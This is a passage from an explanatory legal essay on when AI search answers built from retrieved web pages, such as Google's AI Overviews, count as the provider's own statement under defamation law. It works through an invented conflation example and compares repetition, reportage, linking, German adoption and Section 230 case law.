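# When an AI search answer built from web sources counts as the provider's own statement

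## What is a retrieval-augmented answer, and why does it matter whose statement it is?

A retrieval-augmented answer is text that a language model writes using web pages retrieved by a search. The best-known example is Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary search results, which Google says have more than 2 billion users. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity also produce such answers when they search the web. The answers usually come with links to web pages.

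Some of these answers contain false and damaging claims about real people and firms. The injured party may then seek redress from the provider (the company that runs the tool) or from whoever wrote the source pages (the web pages the system retrieved or cited). Search engine operators have long had a good reply to such complaints, which is that they only point to what other people wrote. Courts disagree about whether that reply still works once software has rewritten the material. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), treated an AI Overview as Google's own content, while a Berlin court in early June saw only a new format for search results, according to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*.

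### The Northgate example

In an invented example, page A is a review in which a customer writes that Northgate Solar kept a deposit, and page B is a news report that the attorney general has sued Northfield Solar. The two companies are unrelated, and no attorney general has ever sued Northgate. Whether Northgate kept the deposit is open to dispute. A user asks an AI search tool, "Has anyone sued Northgate Solar?"

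### From the question to the answer

The system first determines whether to write an answer at all. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), an overview appears only where the company's systems determine that generative AI can be especially helpful. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. They got an overview for 13.7% of all queries but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions, as the Northgate user's query was.

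The system then turns the question into searches. In what Google calls "query fan-out", the model generates several related queries, so a question about a lawn full of weeds also leads to a search for the best herbicides. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, could observe this step in the small OpenAI model they tested because the developer interface returns the queries. They sent it 651 questions about American home internet service, each thirteen times. The model wrote roughly four keyword queries per question, kept 43% of the user's words, and added a brand the user had not mentioned to 28% of the queries. For the Northgate question, one query might be "solar company attorney general lawsuit", which would bring in Page B.

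The next step is retrieval, which Google describes as the work of its core ranking systems. These systems fetch relevant pages from the search index. Yet Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. An overview is therefore more than a summary of the results the user would otherwise have read.

Many systems cut the pages into passages and rank the passages. The test engine in *SAGEO Arena* (2026) ranks them in two rounds: a fast search over all passages, then a second model that scores each passage against the query. The engine also attaches information about the whole page to every passage, since a passage taken alone can lose its context. For example, if a paragraph of Page B refers only to "the company", the model cannot tell from that paragraph that the company is Northfield. The model that Chen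 and Koudas tested consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its list and 3.5% of those in places eleven to twenty.

Up to here the system has mostly chosen. In the generation step it writes. The model receives the question, the selected material and an instruction. A template that researchers use for this purpose, printed in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), tells the model to use only the search results and to follow every sentence with a citation that fully supports it. Commercial providers may word theirs differently, and no wording guarantees obedience. Three things can happen to the source material at this point:

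- The model rewords it. "They kept my deposit" may come out as "Northgate has failed to refund deposits", and one deposit has become several.
- The model joins it. When the facts concern different people or firms, joining them produces conflation: one false statement that appears on no source page. Google has described the risk itself. In Google's *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026), a filing with the British competition regulator, the company gives the example of a user who asks for the population of London. The searches may return figures for London in Canada too, and the model has to discard them.
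- The model adds to it, from what it absorbed in training. In 46% of the cases where the model in Chen and Koudas's tests mentioned a brand that the question had not named, no cited page named that brand either. Such a mention can still be accurate. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 separate claims in AI Overviews and found that 4.1% conflicted with the cited pages, while the page text they could retrieve did not address another 7.0%.

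The final element is the links, which *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) says can be attached in two ways. In one, the model writes the answer and its citations together in a single pass, so it generates the citations just as it generates the sentences. In the other, the system first selects sentences of evidence, groups them, and then builds the text from the groups. Either way, the reader sees something like the layout in the Munich judgment, where a link symbol beside a passage opens a box of search results. Those results may serve as a reference or as further reading, and the symbol is the same for both. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) notes that an answer can include a link that doesn't support its sentence.

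An outsider cannot easily trace a sentence in the answer back to its source. Google told the CMA that it is inherently difficult to determine which content made a "significant" contribution to a response. The CMA accepted that this is technically difficult. Its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) drops the reference to a "significant" contribution and instead requires Google to take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately. A court trying to trace a false sentence may face the same difficulty, at least without the provider's internal records.

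### Five possible outputs

The same question can produce different answers. When Chen and Koudas ran a question twice on one day, the two sets of cited pages overlapped by only 15%. So the Northgate user might see any of the following.

1. A list of links to Page A and Page B, with their titles.
2. A verbatim quotation with its source: 'A customer review on Page A reads: "Northgate kept my deposit."'
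3. A paraphrase with its source named: "According to a customer review on Page A, Northgate did not return a deposit."
4. A faithful summary in the system's own voice: "Northgate did not return a customer's deposit", with a link to Page A.
5. "Yes, Northgate has been sued by the attorney general", with links to both pages.

Computer scientists distinguish extractive systems from abstractive ones. As *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains, an extractive system takes its content directly from third-party sources, and a purely extractive one can only arrange existing pieces. An abstractive system paraphrases, summarizes or synthesizes. Outputs 1 and 2 are extractive, and the other three are abstractive. Output 3 attributes the claim in its text, while output 4 identifies the source only through a link. Output 4 is faithful, meaning that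 its source page supports it, but it may still be false because the customer may have lied. Output 5 is both unfaithful and false. The paper argues that technical differences of this kind change the legal analysis of whether a provider has immunity and whether it would be liable without it.

### Who wrote it, who seems to speak, and who must answer

The word "author" can mean whoever composed a statement, whoever readers think is making it, or whoever is legally responsible for it. These may be different parties.

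In older media, one party may write a statement while another is understood to be making it or is held responsible for it. A speechwriter writes a minister's speech, but the audience hears it as the minister's own, and the minister has to answer for it. When a newspaper prints a reader's letter, everyone understands that the reader wrote it and is the one speaking, but under the traditional law of defamation the newspaper can be liable along with the reader.

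Arguments about AI answers often move from who composed the text to who is legally responsible for it. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) point out that AI Overviews rewrite other people's words rather than just quoting them, with editorial discretion like that behind a newspaper article. They conclude that Google should be liable as a newspaper is. They connect the rewriting to liability by arguing that a company that hired human writers for its summaries would be liable for the writers' mistakes. That argument is reasonable, but it is about how the law should treat companies and does not follow from the rewriting alone.

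Google's own position also depends on keeping the questions separate. Its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* explains that generative AI learns patterns from data and uses them "to create something new", and warns that overviews "can and will make mistakes". In Munich, the company argued that its search engine merely displays other people's information automatically and that Google does not adopt that information as its own. The two positions can be consistent, because software can produce a new sentence without its operator endorsing the content, though a reader may not see it that way.

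### The legal terms

Defamation law protects reputation. Roughly, a defamatory statement is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person or company that reaches at least one other person and tends to damage the subject's reputation. "The attorney general sued Northgate" fits this description. Whether the defendant must also have been careless or worse depends on the country and the type of claimant.

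In this branch of law, a publisher is anyone who communicates a statement to someone else, so a neighbour who passes on gossip counts. In everyday use, the word means a newspaper or a book company. Schneier and Sanders use it in roughly the everyday sense when they contrast publishers, who decide what they print, with carriers such as telephone companies, who transmit whatever callers say and are not held responsible for it.

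Republication means repeating another person's statement to a new audience. The person who repeats it is usually as responsible for it as if he had said it first. Adoption requires more than repetition, because the person must present the statement in a way that makes him appear to take responsibility for its content. German lawyers call this making a statement one's own, which Google denied doing in Munich.

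If repeating a statement always made a service liable for it, no search engine or web forum could operate safely. Legislatures and courts have therefore created intermediary protection, rules that shield a service from liability for content that others supply. In the United States the main rule is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from another content provider. In the European Union the Digital Services Act protects hosting services on certain conditions, mainly that they act once they know of illegal content. Because both rules concern other people's content, neither protects a company from liability for its own assertion, meaning a statement that the law attributes to the company.

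### What Northgate stands to gain or lose

The classification determines when liability can begin. According to the German law firm SKW Schwarz, once an AI output counts as the provider's own statement, the provider is in principle liable as if it had authored the content, and the special privileges of search engines and hosts apply to a limited extent at most. Northgate could then object to the first display of a false answer. An intermediary, by contrast, usually has to act only after it learns of the violation. Google argued in Munich that it could be liable only after someone had drawn its attention to an obvious infringement. In German law, liability for one's own statement is called direct, and an intermediary's liability is called indirect. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the choice of direct liability in the Munich case unusual.

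The difference matters in practice to Northgate because a company seldom knows what an AI tool has told strangers about it. By the time it finds out and complains, customers may have gone elsewhere. However, a provider that answers millions of questions cannot have a person check each reply in advance, and under a notice rule, a complaint at least identifies the sentence to review. In the United States, Section 230, where it applies, generally protects a service even if it has received a complaint and left the content up.

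The classification can also decide whether Northgate has anyone to sue. If the story about the deposit in outputs 1 to 4 is a lie, Northgate can try to find the customer who told it. Output 5 has no such person behind it, because the customer wrote only about a deposit and the journalist reported correctly on a lawsuit against Northfield. If the law treats the sentence in output 5 as other people's information, Northgate's claim against the provider fails in the United States and has to wait for notice in Germany, even though neither the customer nor the journalist made the statement.

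This gap was one of the Munich court's reasons for its ruling, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. It is a strong reason, but it does not settle the matter everywhere, because Section 230 already leaves some injured people without a defendant, such as when an anonymous user posts a lie and nobody can trace the account.

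## When does repeating someone else's statement make it your own?

Courts dealt with people who repeated accusations long before software began repeating them. Defamation law starts from the strict rule that anyone who repeats a statement is responsible for it, whether or not they adopt it as their own. Tests for whether someone has adopted a statement developed partly as limits on that rule and partly in other branches of law.

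### The repetition rule

American lawyers usually cite the rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow. Under section 578, anyone who "repeats or otherwise republishes defamatory matter" is liable "as if he had originally published it" (reprinted in a course handout, Yale Law Tech, 2021).

Someone who repeats a defamatory allegation can still be liable for it after naming the source. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Is Accurately Repeating a Defamatory Allegation Itself Defamatory?* gives the example of Don, who writes that Teresa alleges Paul committed armed robbery. Don's sentence is literally true, since Teresa did allege it, yet Paul can often sue Don if the allegation is false. Expressing doubt about the allegation may not prevent liability either. In Martin v. Wilson Publishing (1985), a newspaper reported a rumour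 that a local developer was guilty of arson. It added that some residents "stretch available facts" in connecting him with the fires, and that fire officials suspected local kids. The Rhode Island court held that the report could still be defamatory.

English law has the same rule. In *Lewis v Daily Telegraph* (1964), which the Court of Appeal quoted in *Roberts v Gable* (2007), Lord Devlin wrote that in libel "a hearsay statement is the same as a direct statement". Suppose A accuses B of theft, and C prints that A has accused B of theft. If B sues, C can win by proving that B committed the theft, but not by proving that A made the accusation, even if C named A and believed the accusation.

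Repeating an accusation can make it your own statement because the repetition also does damage. Most people do not discount an accusation much for being second-hand, and a repetition can do more harm than the original. In Truth (N.Z.) Ltd v Holloway, a New Zealand case from 1960, a newspaper printed a slander that would have done almost no damage had it stayed where it was first spoken. An AI answer can likewise do more harm than the customer review it repeats, if hardly anyone had read the review.

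Printing a denial beside an accusation does not always protect the publisher. Around 2001, the Daily Mail repeated another newspaper's claims about a former nanny of the Blair family and included a denial, but the nanny sued. The English court held that a judge should dismiss such a claim early only if the denial so obviously cancels the accusation that a jury would have nothing to decide.

The rule treats someone who repeats a statement like its author, who is not always liable. In the United States, a public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it, while a private person generally has to show negligence. In England, libel is a matter of strict liability (Binns and Edwards, 2024, *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*), so the claimant need not show that the defendant intended any harm.

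American law makes several exceptions to the rule. A privilege for fair reports protects accurate accounts of court and government proceedings. A person may also pass on a rumour, described as a rumour, if their relationship with the listener makes that reasonable, and the Restatement gives the example of a parent who tells his daughter of a rumour that her fiancé is an embezzler. Since Layne v. Tribune Co., a 1933 Florida case, many states have also protected newspapers that reprint a story from a news agency with a reputation for reliability. Courts that accept this "wire service defence" generally expect the newspaper to leave the substance of the story unchanged, which makes the defence hard to apply to any system that rewrites what it retrieves.

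In the Northgate example, the repetition rule applies to output 3, the paraphrase that begins "According to a customer review". If the customer invented the story about the deposit, the provider has repeated a falsehood despite the attribution. Leaving aside any special protection for online services, Northgate would not have to show that the provider agreed with the customer.

### People who only deliver

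A newsagent also brings libels to the public, but he has usually not read them. Section 581 of the Restatement therefore applies a less strict rule to someone who "only delivers or transmits" what a third person has published. He is liable only if he "knows or has reason to know of its defamatory character". The section does not require him to look for defamatory material, but he has reason to know of it if he has information from which a reasonably intelligent person would infer that the material is defamatory, or would act as if it were.

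A distributor's liability for someone else's statement can depend on whether it knew, or had reason to know, of the statement. In Vizetelly v Mudie's Select Library (1900), an English lending library lost after it overlooked publishers' notices in the trade press asking for copies of a book back and kept circulating it. In Cubby v. CompuServe (1991), an online service carried an outside contractor's newsletter without reviewing it before it went up. A federal court in New York treated the service as a distributor and dismissed the claim because the service had neither known of the statements nor had reason to know.

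England also has a statutory defence for "innocent disseminators", dating from 1996, which Binns and Edwards describe as largely ignored nowadays.

The lighter rule in section 581 covers someone who "only" delivers a statement. A librarian who hands over a book has delivered it. If he writes on a card that, according to chapter four, the mayor takes bribes, he has repeated the charge himself, and section 578 applies to the card. Of the five Northgate outputs, the list of links comes closest to delivery. The verbatim quotation in output 2 looks more like a newspaper quoting a source, and newspapers are republishers. The lighter rule is even harder for a provider to claim when its system composes a new sentence.

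### Reporting that an accusation exists

Sometimes the public has reason to know about an accusation even if it is false. If a senator calls a judge corrupt, for example, the accusation is news about the senator. Some courts have therefore made an exception for neutral reporting, and under that exception it begins to matter whether the publisher adopts the accusation as its own.

The leading American case is the Second Circuit's *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977). Scientists who defended the insecticide DDT had cited rising totals in the conservation group's annual Christmas bird count as evidence that birds were thriving. In 1972 Robert Arbib, who edited the society's journal, replied that the totals had risen because there were more birdwatchers, and that any "scientist" who said otherwise was being paid to lie or was parroting something he knew little about. John Devlin of the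 New York Times telephoned Arbib, who named five scientists. Devlin reached three of them and printed the charge together with their angry replies. Three scientists sued, and a jury awarded them $20,000 or $21,000 each.

The appeals court reversed. It held that when a responsible and well-known organisation makes serious accusations against a public figure, a journalist has a constitutional right to "accurate and disinterested reporting" of them, whatever his private views. The report need not be perfectly accurate, as long as the journalist reasonably and in good faith believes that it conveys the charges correctly. But a publisher who "espouses or concurs in" the charges, or deliberately distorts them to launch an attack of his own, loses this protection and becomes responsible for the accusation.

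*Edwards* is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The judges added that the Times would have won without the new privilege, because nothing showed that Devlin seriously doubted the charge. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, most courts that have considered neutral reportage have rejected it, though not by an overwhelming majority. In *Norton v. Glenn* (2004), Pennsylvania's supreme court let a case go ahead against a newspaper that had accurately reported a councilman's sexual accusations against two other local politicians. The newspaper had included a denial and had not endorsed the accusations.

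English judges adopted the idea as "reportage", and *Roberts v Gable* is the fullest account of it. In October 2003 Searchlight, a magazine hostile to the far right, described a feud inside the British National Party over money collected at a rally. One faction had accused two men of stealing it. The two men replied in a letter that Christopher Roberts had stolen it, and that he and his brother Barry had then threatened to "kneecap, torture and kill" them and their families. Searchlight reported both versions. The brothers sued and lost, although Gerry Gable, who wrote the article, had not asked them for comment and believed the allegations against them.

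Lord Justice Ward explained that a journalist reporting a quarrel between two people can escape the repetition rule because the rule and its exception, reportage, concern different defences. The repetition rule governs the defence of truth, while reportage is a form of privilege, which protects some publications whether or not they are true. If the privilege fails, the journalist may still be able to show that he acted responsibly. Otherwise he has to prove that the charge is true.

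To qualify, the report must concern a matter of public interest. Read as a whole, it must convey that someone made the allegation, not that the allegation is true. The journalist loses the protection if he "adopts the report and makes it his own", or if he fails to report in a fair, disinterested and neutral way. The test is objective, so Gable kept the protection despite his private belief, and a journalist's claim that he meant to be neutral is not enough by itself. A court could apply this part of the test to machine-written text, since it depends on the effect of the words.

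The judges had to decide how much loaded wording a report can contain and still be neutral. Gable had written that "perhaps" the police were now more interested in the brothers, and that the letter "explains" that Roberts stole the money. Unlike "alleges", "explains" suggests to a careful reader that the explanation is correct. Lord Justice Ward hesitated over "perhaps", which could be read as Gable's own suggestion that the police should investigate, but decided it was sarcasm. Lord Justice Sedley thought the argument for adoption fanciful and warned against treating a report as adoption "in the absence of clear words". AI answers often use verbs like "explains" and "notes". On this reasoning, one such verb would not amount to adoption, at least in an article that plainly reports a quarrel.

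By contrast, the defence failed in Galloway v Telegraph Group (2006), which the Court of Appeal discussed in *Roberts*. A Daily Telegraph reporter had found documents in Baghdad about George Galloway, a member of parliament. The newspaper would have had the privilege if it had published them without comment or further allegations, at least after giving Galloway a fair chance to respond. Instead it alleged that he had taken Iraqi money for personal gain, which the documents did not clearly state. The court held that the newspaper had "adopted and embellished" its source. The defence also failed for a book that reported a serious charge against a man named Charman. According to Press Gazette, the judges found that its author had partially adopted the charge and had not reported it neutrally.

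The Defamation Act 2013 has since replaced the privilege with a statutory public interest defence, but it kept a provision for accurate and impartial accounts of a dispute to which the claimant was a party.

Neither version of the exception fits an ordinary AI answer well. One customer's complaint about a deposit is not a charge by a prominent organisation, and Northgate is probably not a public figure. The complaint isn't a two-sided public dispute either. An answer about a dispute between politicians would be more likely to qualify, provided it gave both sides and added nothing.

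### Links and search results

A link may send many readers to a defamatory statement without repeating it. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Crookes v. Newton* (2011), Jon Newton ran a website with commentary on free speech and the internet. One of his articles linked to other sites with material about Wayne Crookes that Crookes said was defamatory. One link led straight to an article, while the other led to a site where the reader still had to find the articles. Crookes did not call anything on Newton's own page defamatory.

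All nine judges ruled for Newton, but on three different grounds.

- Six held that a link by itself is never publication of what it leads to. They compared it to a footnote, which tells the reader that something exists without communicating the content. The person who links becomes a publisher only if he presents the material in a way that "actually repeats the defamatory content".
- Chief Justice McLachlin and Justice Fish largely agreed, but would also have found publication where the surrounding text adopts or endorses the specific content behind the link. A general reference to a website would not be enough.
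- Justice Deschamps thought a blanket exemption too crude. For her the issue was whether the defendant had deliberately made the libel readily available, playing more than a passive role, and whether anyone had received it. She found that the direct link met the first condition. Crookes lost because the evidence did not support an inference that anyone had followed it and read the article, although Newton's page had 1,788 views.

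The majority distinguishes pointing to a statement from repeating it, and an AI answer with links does both. Under the majority's test, the link to Page A below output 4 would not make the provider responsible for what Page A says. But the sentence above the link, "Northgate did not return a customer's deposit", repeats what Page A says, so the provider cannot use the link to avoid responsibility, whether or not it endorses the claim.

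In *Magyar Jeti Zrt v. Hungary*, decided in December 2018, the European Court of Human Rights preferred a list of questions to a single rule. Hebrew University's *Don't Shoot the Messenger* (2019) recounts that the case began when football supporters entered a school and threatened Roma pupils. A Hungarian news site reported the incident and mentioned an interview about it. According to the court, the words "uploaded to YouTube" appeared in green and linked to the video. The speaker in the interview had connected the attackers to Jobbik, a political party, which sued eight defendants. Although the article never named the party, the Hungarian courts held that posting the link amounted to spreading the libel, and they treated good faith as irrelevant.

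The Strasbourg judges found that this breached the news site's freedom of expression. Links, they reasoned, direct people to content that is already public and that the linker does not control and the owner may later change. A national court therefore has to look at each case individually, and they identified five questions:

1. Did the journalist endorse the content?
2. Did he repeat it without endorsing it?
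3. Did he merely link to it, without endorsing or repeating it?
4. Did he know, or could he reasonably have known, that it was defamatory or otherwise unlawful?
5. Did he act in good faith, follow the ethics of journalism and take the care expected of responsible journalism?

The answers to all five questions favored the news site. The court also addressed repetition, although the case did not involve it. It held that journalists need not formally distance themselves from every quotation that might damage someone, but that they may be liable in some circumstances even for repeating a statement without endorsing it, such as when they act carelessly or in bad faith. The first three questions apply easily to an AI answer. The other two concern a journalist's knowledge and conduct, so for an automated system a court would have to ask them about the company that designed and runs it.

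Search results are harder to classify because the operator's software chooses and arranges the words. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), a Google search for an English company's trading names produced a snippet, the short text under a result, that attached words like "scam" to its services. The judge held that Google was not a publisher at all, even after a complaint, mainly because the snippet was produced automatically and no human reviewed it when it appeared. Binns and Edwards now consider this a questionable precedent. They argue that companies program and tune their systems for commercial ends, so it is a fallacy to treat the output as something the algorithm did by itself. Some courts have moved in the same direction. The English Court of Appeal later held in *Tamiz v Google*, a case about blog hosting, that Google could become a publisher once it had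 notice. An Australian court rejected the *Metropolitan* approach in 2012, reasoning that search engines "operate precisely as intended by those who own them". A Canadian court, however, followed *Metropolitan*.

### Advertisers' claims and company websites

Courts have also used adoption to decide cases outside defamation. The High Court of Australia's *Google Inc v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2013) concerned consumer law, which forbids companies to mislead the public. Four advertisers had paid for "sponsored links", advertisements above the ordinary results, that contained misleading claims. According to the law firm Bartier Perry's *Google reversed?* (2013), a lower court had ruled that Google adopted the content and so misled users itself.

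The High Court of Australia unanimously disagreed. Mulcahy and Paterson set out the majority's test for an intermediary that passes on someone else's misleading claim. A court asks whether reasonable people in the audience for the claim would think the company had "adopted or endorsed" it. In its own summary, the court explained that Google had not created the advertisements and that ordinary users would have understood the claims as the advertisers'. Google did not become the author just because its advertising system included keyword insertion, a feature that could place the user's search words in an advertisement.

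Justice Hayne reached the same result without this test. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Express law No. 182*, he did not accept that the case depended entirely on whether Google had endorsed or adopted the claims. Even on the majority's view, a company can adopt a claim only if it came from someone else. Advertisers wrote all the sponsored links or had them written, but nobody outside Google writes the sentences in an AI Overview. The decision therefore helps a provider less than the result suggests.

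American securities law distinguishes helping to prepare a statement from approving it. In 2008 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, issued guidance on company websites that covers when a company is responsible to investors for an outside article its site links to. The company can be responsible through entanglement, if it took part in preparing the information before publication, or through adoption, if it explicitly or implicitly endorsed or approved the information afterwards. Implied approval depends on the context of the link, the risk that investors will be confused about whose information it is, and how the company presents the information. A company that links only to flattering articles about itself may appear to approve them, and a disclaimer alone does not free it from responsibility.

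Entanglement is the closest of these older ideas to what happens in the generation step, since it can make a company responsible for a text the company helped prepare but never vouched for. Applying the guidance directly would be a stretch, because it protects investors, who rely on a company to speak truthfully about itself, and Google has no comparable relationship with Northgate.

### The German standard

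Under German law, a website operator makes someone else's content its own ("sich zu eigen machen") when it has taken responsibility for that content in a way that outsiders can recognise. LG München I took this test from a 2018 judgment on search engines by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. A court applies the test from the standpoint of a reasonable average user, considering all the relevant circumstances together. It should be cautious about finding that an operator has identified itself with other people's content.

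Like the Australian test, the formula is applied from an ordinary user's point of view, but its call for restraint favours the operator. The Federal Court did not require Google to check pages before listing them in ordinary search results. It reasoned that an operator has no contact with the authors and cannot establish the facts, and that people could not make sensible use of the internet without search engines. The operator must act once it receives specific notice of an obvious violation.

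An operator's duty to act can depend on notice even when the content is its own. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court ruled on a complaint that Google's autocomplete linked a company with Scientology. The court treated the suggestions as Google's own content and held Google responsible for them in principle, because its program generated them from users' search data. But it required Google to act only after learning of a possible violation.

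### What the tests have in common

Endorsement is the most obvious shared factor. The opening "Yes" in output 5 of the Northgate example confirms the accusation to the user, which "a customer alleges" would not do. Courts infer endorsement from wording and setting, and do not need proof that the speaker believed what he said. Presentation therefore matters too. For example, a sponsored link that users recognise as an advertisement remains the advertiser's claim, although it appears on Google's page.

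Selection carries less weight, because every editor and search engine selects. Gable's choice to report the feud did not make its accusations his own. Selection becomes evidence of adoption when it is one-sided, as with the company that links only to praise. An AI search system that cites three pages out of 26 has selected heavily, but that alone would not amount to adoption under most of these tests. It would matter more if the system left out the pages that contradicted the accusation, because a neutral report has to be fair to both sides.

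Altering a statement is a stronger sign that the publisher has made it its own. The Telegraph lost its privilege by altering what it reported, and the New York Times would have lost its privilege if it had deliberately distorted what it reported. Small changes of wording need not have that effect, since *Edwards* did not require literal accuracy. An alteration seems to go too far when it adds an accusation that the source did not make. Output 5 does this, so strictly speaking it does not adopt anyone's accusation, because no one had made one about a lawsuit against Northgate before the system wrote it.

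Notice of a libel can make a carrier liable for it even though the statement remains entirely someone else's. A newsagent who learns that a magazine contains a libel doesn't endorse it by leaving it on the shelf, but he can no longer say that he did not know. A complaint from Northgate could therefore matter even if the court regarded the answer as the customer's words.

The repetition rule applies even when the repeater does not adopt the statement as its own, a point that arguments about AI answers often overlook. Suppose the customer lied and output 3 reports his complaint accurately. The provider is still a republisher under the rule, although it neither endorsed the complaint nor changed its substance. The close match with Page A would even help Northgate by showing that the provider repeated the libel. Whether Northgate wins would then depend on fault, truth or a privilege.

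Adopting someone else's statement matters mainly where the law protects people who pass statements on neutrally, because adoption can remove that protection. When Google argued in Munich that it does not make other people's information its own, it was therefore claiming a search engine's protection. The same argument would not be a defense under the bare repetition rule. Under Section 230, the corresponding dispute is over who provided the information.

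## Does US law treat a synthesized answer as information from someone else?

No American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects an AI search answer, so any prediction has to start from the statute's wording and from cases about older services that copied or reworked other people's writing.

Section 230 exempts online services from the repetition rule when the accusation is someone else's information, so whether a synthesized answer qualifies matters a great deal to anyone who sues over one.

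### The words of the statute

Under paragraph (c)(1) of *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996), no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". Paragraph (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

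Because of the words "in whole or in part", a single text can have two providers. If a customer and a website write a libel together, the website is not protected just because the customer wrote part of it. A website can also be protected for only some of the content on a page.

Congress passed the law in response to a 1995 New York case, Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy. Prodigy ran message boards that received more than 60,000 posts a day, and it deleted some of them as offensive or in bad taste. The court likened Prodigy to a newspaper because it edited its boards, and held it responsible for a libel it had failed to delete. CompuServe, which reviewed nothing in advance, had escaped liability a few years earlier. Services therefore had a reason not to moderate, which Congress wanted to remove. Chief Judge Kozinski wrote in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*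 (2008) that Congress meant to protect "the removal of user-generated content, not the creation of content".

### Material contribution

Nearly every website does something to develop the content it shows, if only by arranging it, so a broad reading of "development" would leave no one protected. In *Roommates.com*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, chose a narrower meaning that other courts have since adopted.

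Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. New subscribers had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, along with their preferences for a roommate on the same points, mostly by choosing from menus. The company put the answers on profile pages and used them to determine which listings each subscriber could see. Two fair housing groups sued under laws against housing discrimination. The company replied that its subscribers had supplied all the answers.

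Kozinski and most of his colleagues held that the company had no protection for the compulsory questions, or for the profiles and searches built on them. He wrote that a website helps to develop unlawful content "if it contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct". This site did so by requiring people to state preferences that the law might forbid. But the company kept its protection for a blank box headed "Additional Comments", where some subscribers asked for white roommates only, because it published those remarks as written and had not invited them.

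According to Kozinski, an editor who corrects the spelling of a user's message or trims it for length keeps the protection if the edits have nothing to do with what makes the message unlawful. But if a user writes that someone did not steal a work of art and the editor deletes the word "not", the editor has turned an innocent message into a libel and has no protection, even though every remaining word came from the user. Kozinski added that the exception for developers would mean nothing if websites had immunity whenever they used data that originally came from third parties.

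But Kozinski also told courts to resolve close cases in favour of immunity, since a clever lawyer can always argue that a site somehow encouraged the illegality. Three judges would have protected the profiles and the search system too. Judge McKeown, who wrote for them, thought Congress had meant to protect sites that collect, organize and analyze third-party content, even where an offline business would be liable for doing the same thing.

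In the Northgate example, the false answer that the attorney general has sued the company resembles the deletion of "not", because the software made the answer defamatory by moving the accusation from Northfield to Northgate. The one-sentence summary of the customer's complaint about a deposit is different. If the customer lied, the summary is defamatory because of the lie, not the rewording.

The material contribution test is an interpretation of the word "development", but the statute also mentions "creation", and Kozinski insisted that the two words must have separate meanings. Northgate's lawyer could argue that a provider whose software writes a new sentence has created that sentence, whoever thought of the accusation first. The provider's lawyer would answer that the customer created the information and the software only changed its form. Much of the dispute over AI answers depends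 on whether "information" means the accusation or the sentence that expresses it.

### Snippets and map pins

Colin O'Kroley searched for his name on Google and found a result that showed the words "indecency with a child" next to the title of one of his lawsuits, separated by an ellipsis. He had never been involved in such a case. The result linked to the Texas Advance Sheet, a service that summarizes Texas court opinions, which had listed his lawsuit directly after someone else's indecency case. Anyone who clicked through would have seen that the two cases were unrelated. O'Kroley sued Google and several others for $19.2 trillion.

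In *Colin O'Kroley v. Fastcase, Inc, et al* (2016), the Sixth Circuit ruled for Google in an opinion by Judge Sutton. Google had removed spaces, changed the font and left the search result up after O'Kroley complained, and Sutton regarded all of this as the ordinary work of a publisher. O'Kroley's best point was about the ellipsis, which seemed to link him to a crime. Sutton answered that Google had not added the ellipsis, since it was already in the Advance Sheet's preview.

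That answer makes the case less helpful to AI providers than it looks. The source of the ellipsis would not have mattered if a search engine could join other people's words however it liked. Henderson and colleagues cite the decision as protecting snippets that summarize web pages. But this snippet only reproduced existing words, so the court did not have to decide whether Google would still have been protected if it had written new ones.

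In *Marshall's Locksmith Service Inc. v. Google, LLC* (2019), Chief Judge Garland considered a service that did produce new information. Fourteen locksmith companies had sued Google, Microsoft and Yahoo over "scam" locksmiths who pretended to be local. Some of the scammers put a false street address on their websites, and the search engines turned it into a pin on a map. Others gave only a phone number with the 202 area code and a statement that they served the Washington area. In those cases, according to the complaint, the search engines placed a pin arbitrarily somewhere in the area, so the map showed an exact location that no website had mentioned.

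The court protected both kinds of pin. Garland reasoned that even the vaguer pins were "constrained by the underlying third-party information", and that the false precision came only from showing every result on a map. He also relied on the software being neutral, meaning it treated honest and dishonest locksmiths alike. He compared the pins to the star ratings on the review site Yelp. The Ninth Circuit had held in Kimzey v. Yelp (2016) that an average of users' scores was still the users' information.

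*Marshall's Locksmith* is probably the best appellate precedent an AI provider has, because the court still applied Section 230 even though the software had added a false detail. In a footnote, however, Garland declined to say that Section 230 covers everything a service derives from third-party information. He wrote that the map pins "hew to" their sources, so the court did not need to decide when derived information becomes the service's own. LexBlog notes that the opinion ends with a warning that the immunity "is not limitless".

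The scam locksmiths also wanted people to believe they were nearby, so the pins passed on the scammers' own falsehood. But no one had planted the claim that the attorney general had sued Northgate, and an answer that stuck to the two source pages could not have included it.

### Endorsing, retelling and leaving things out

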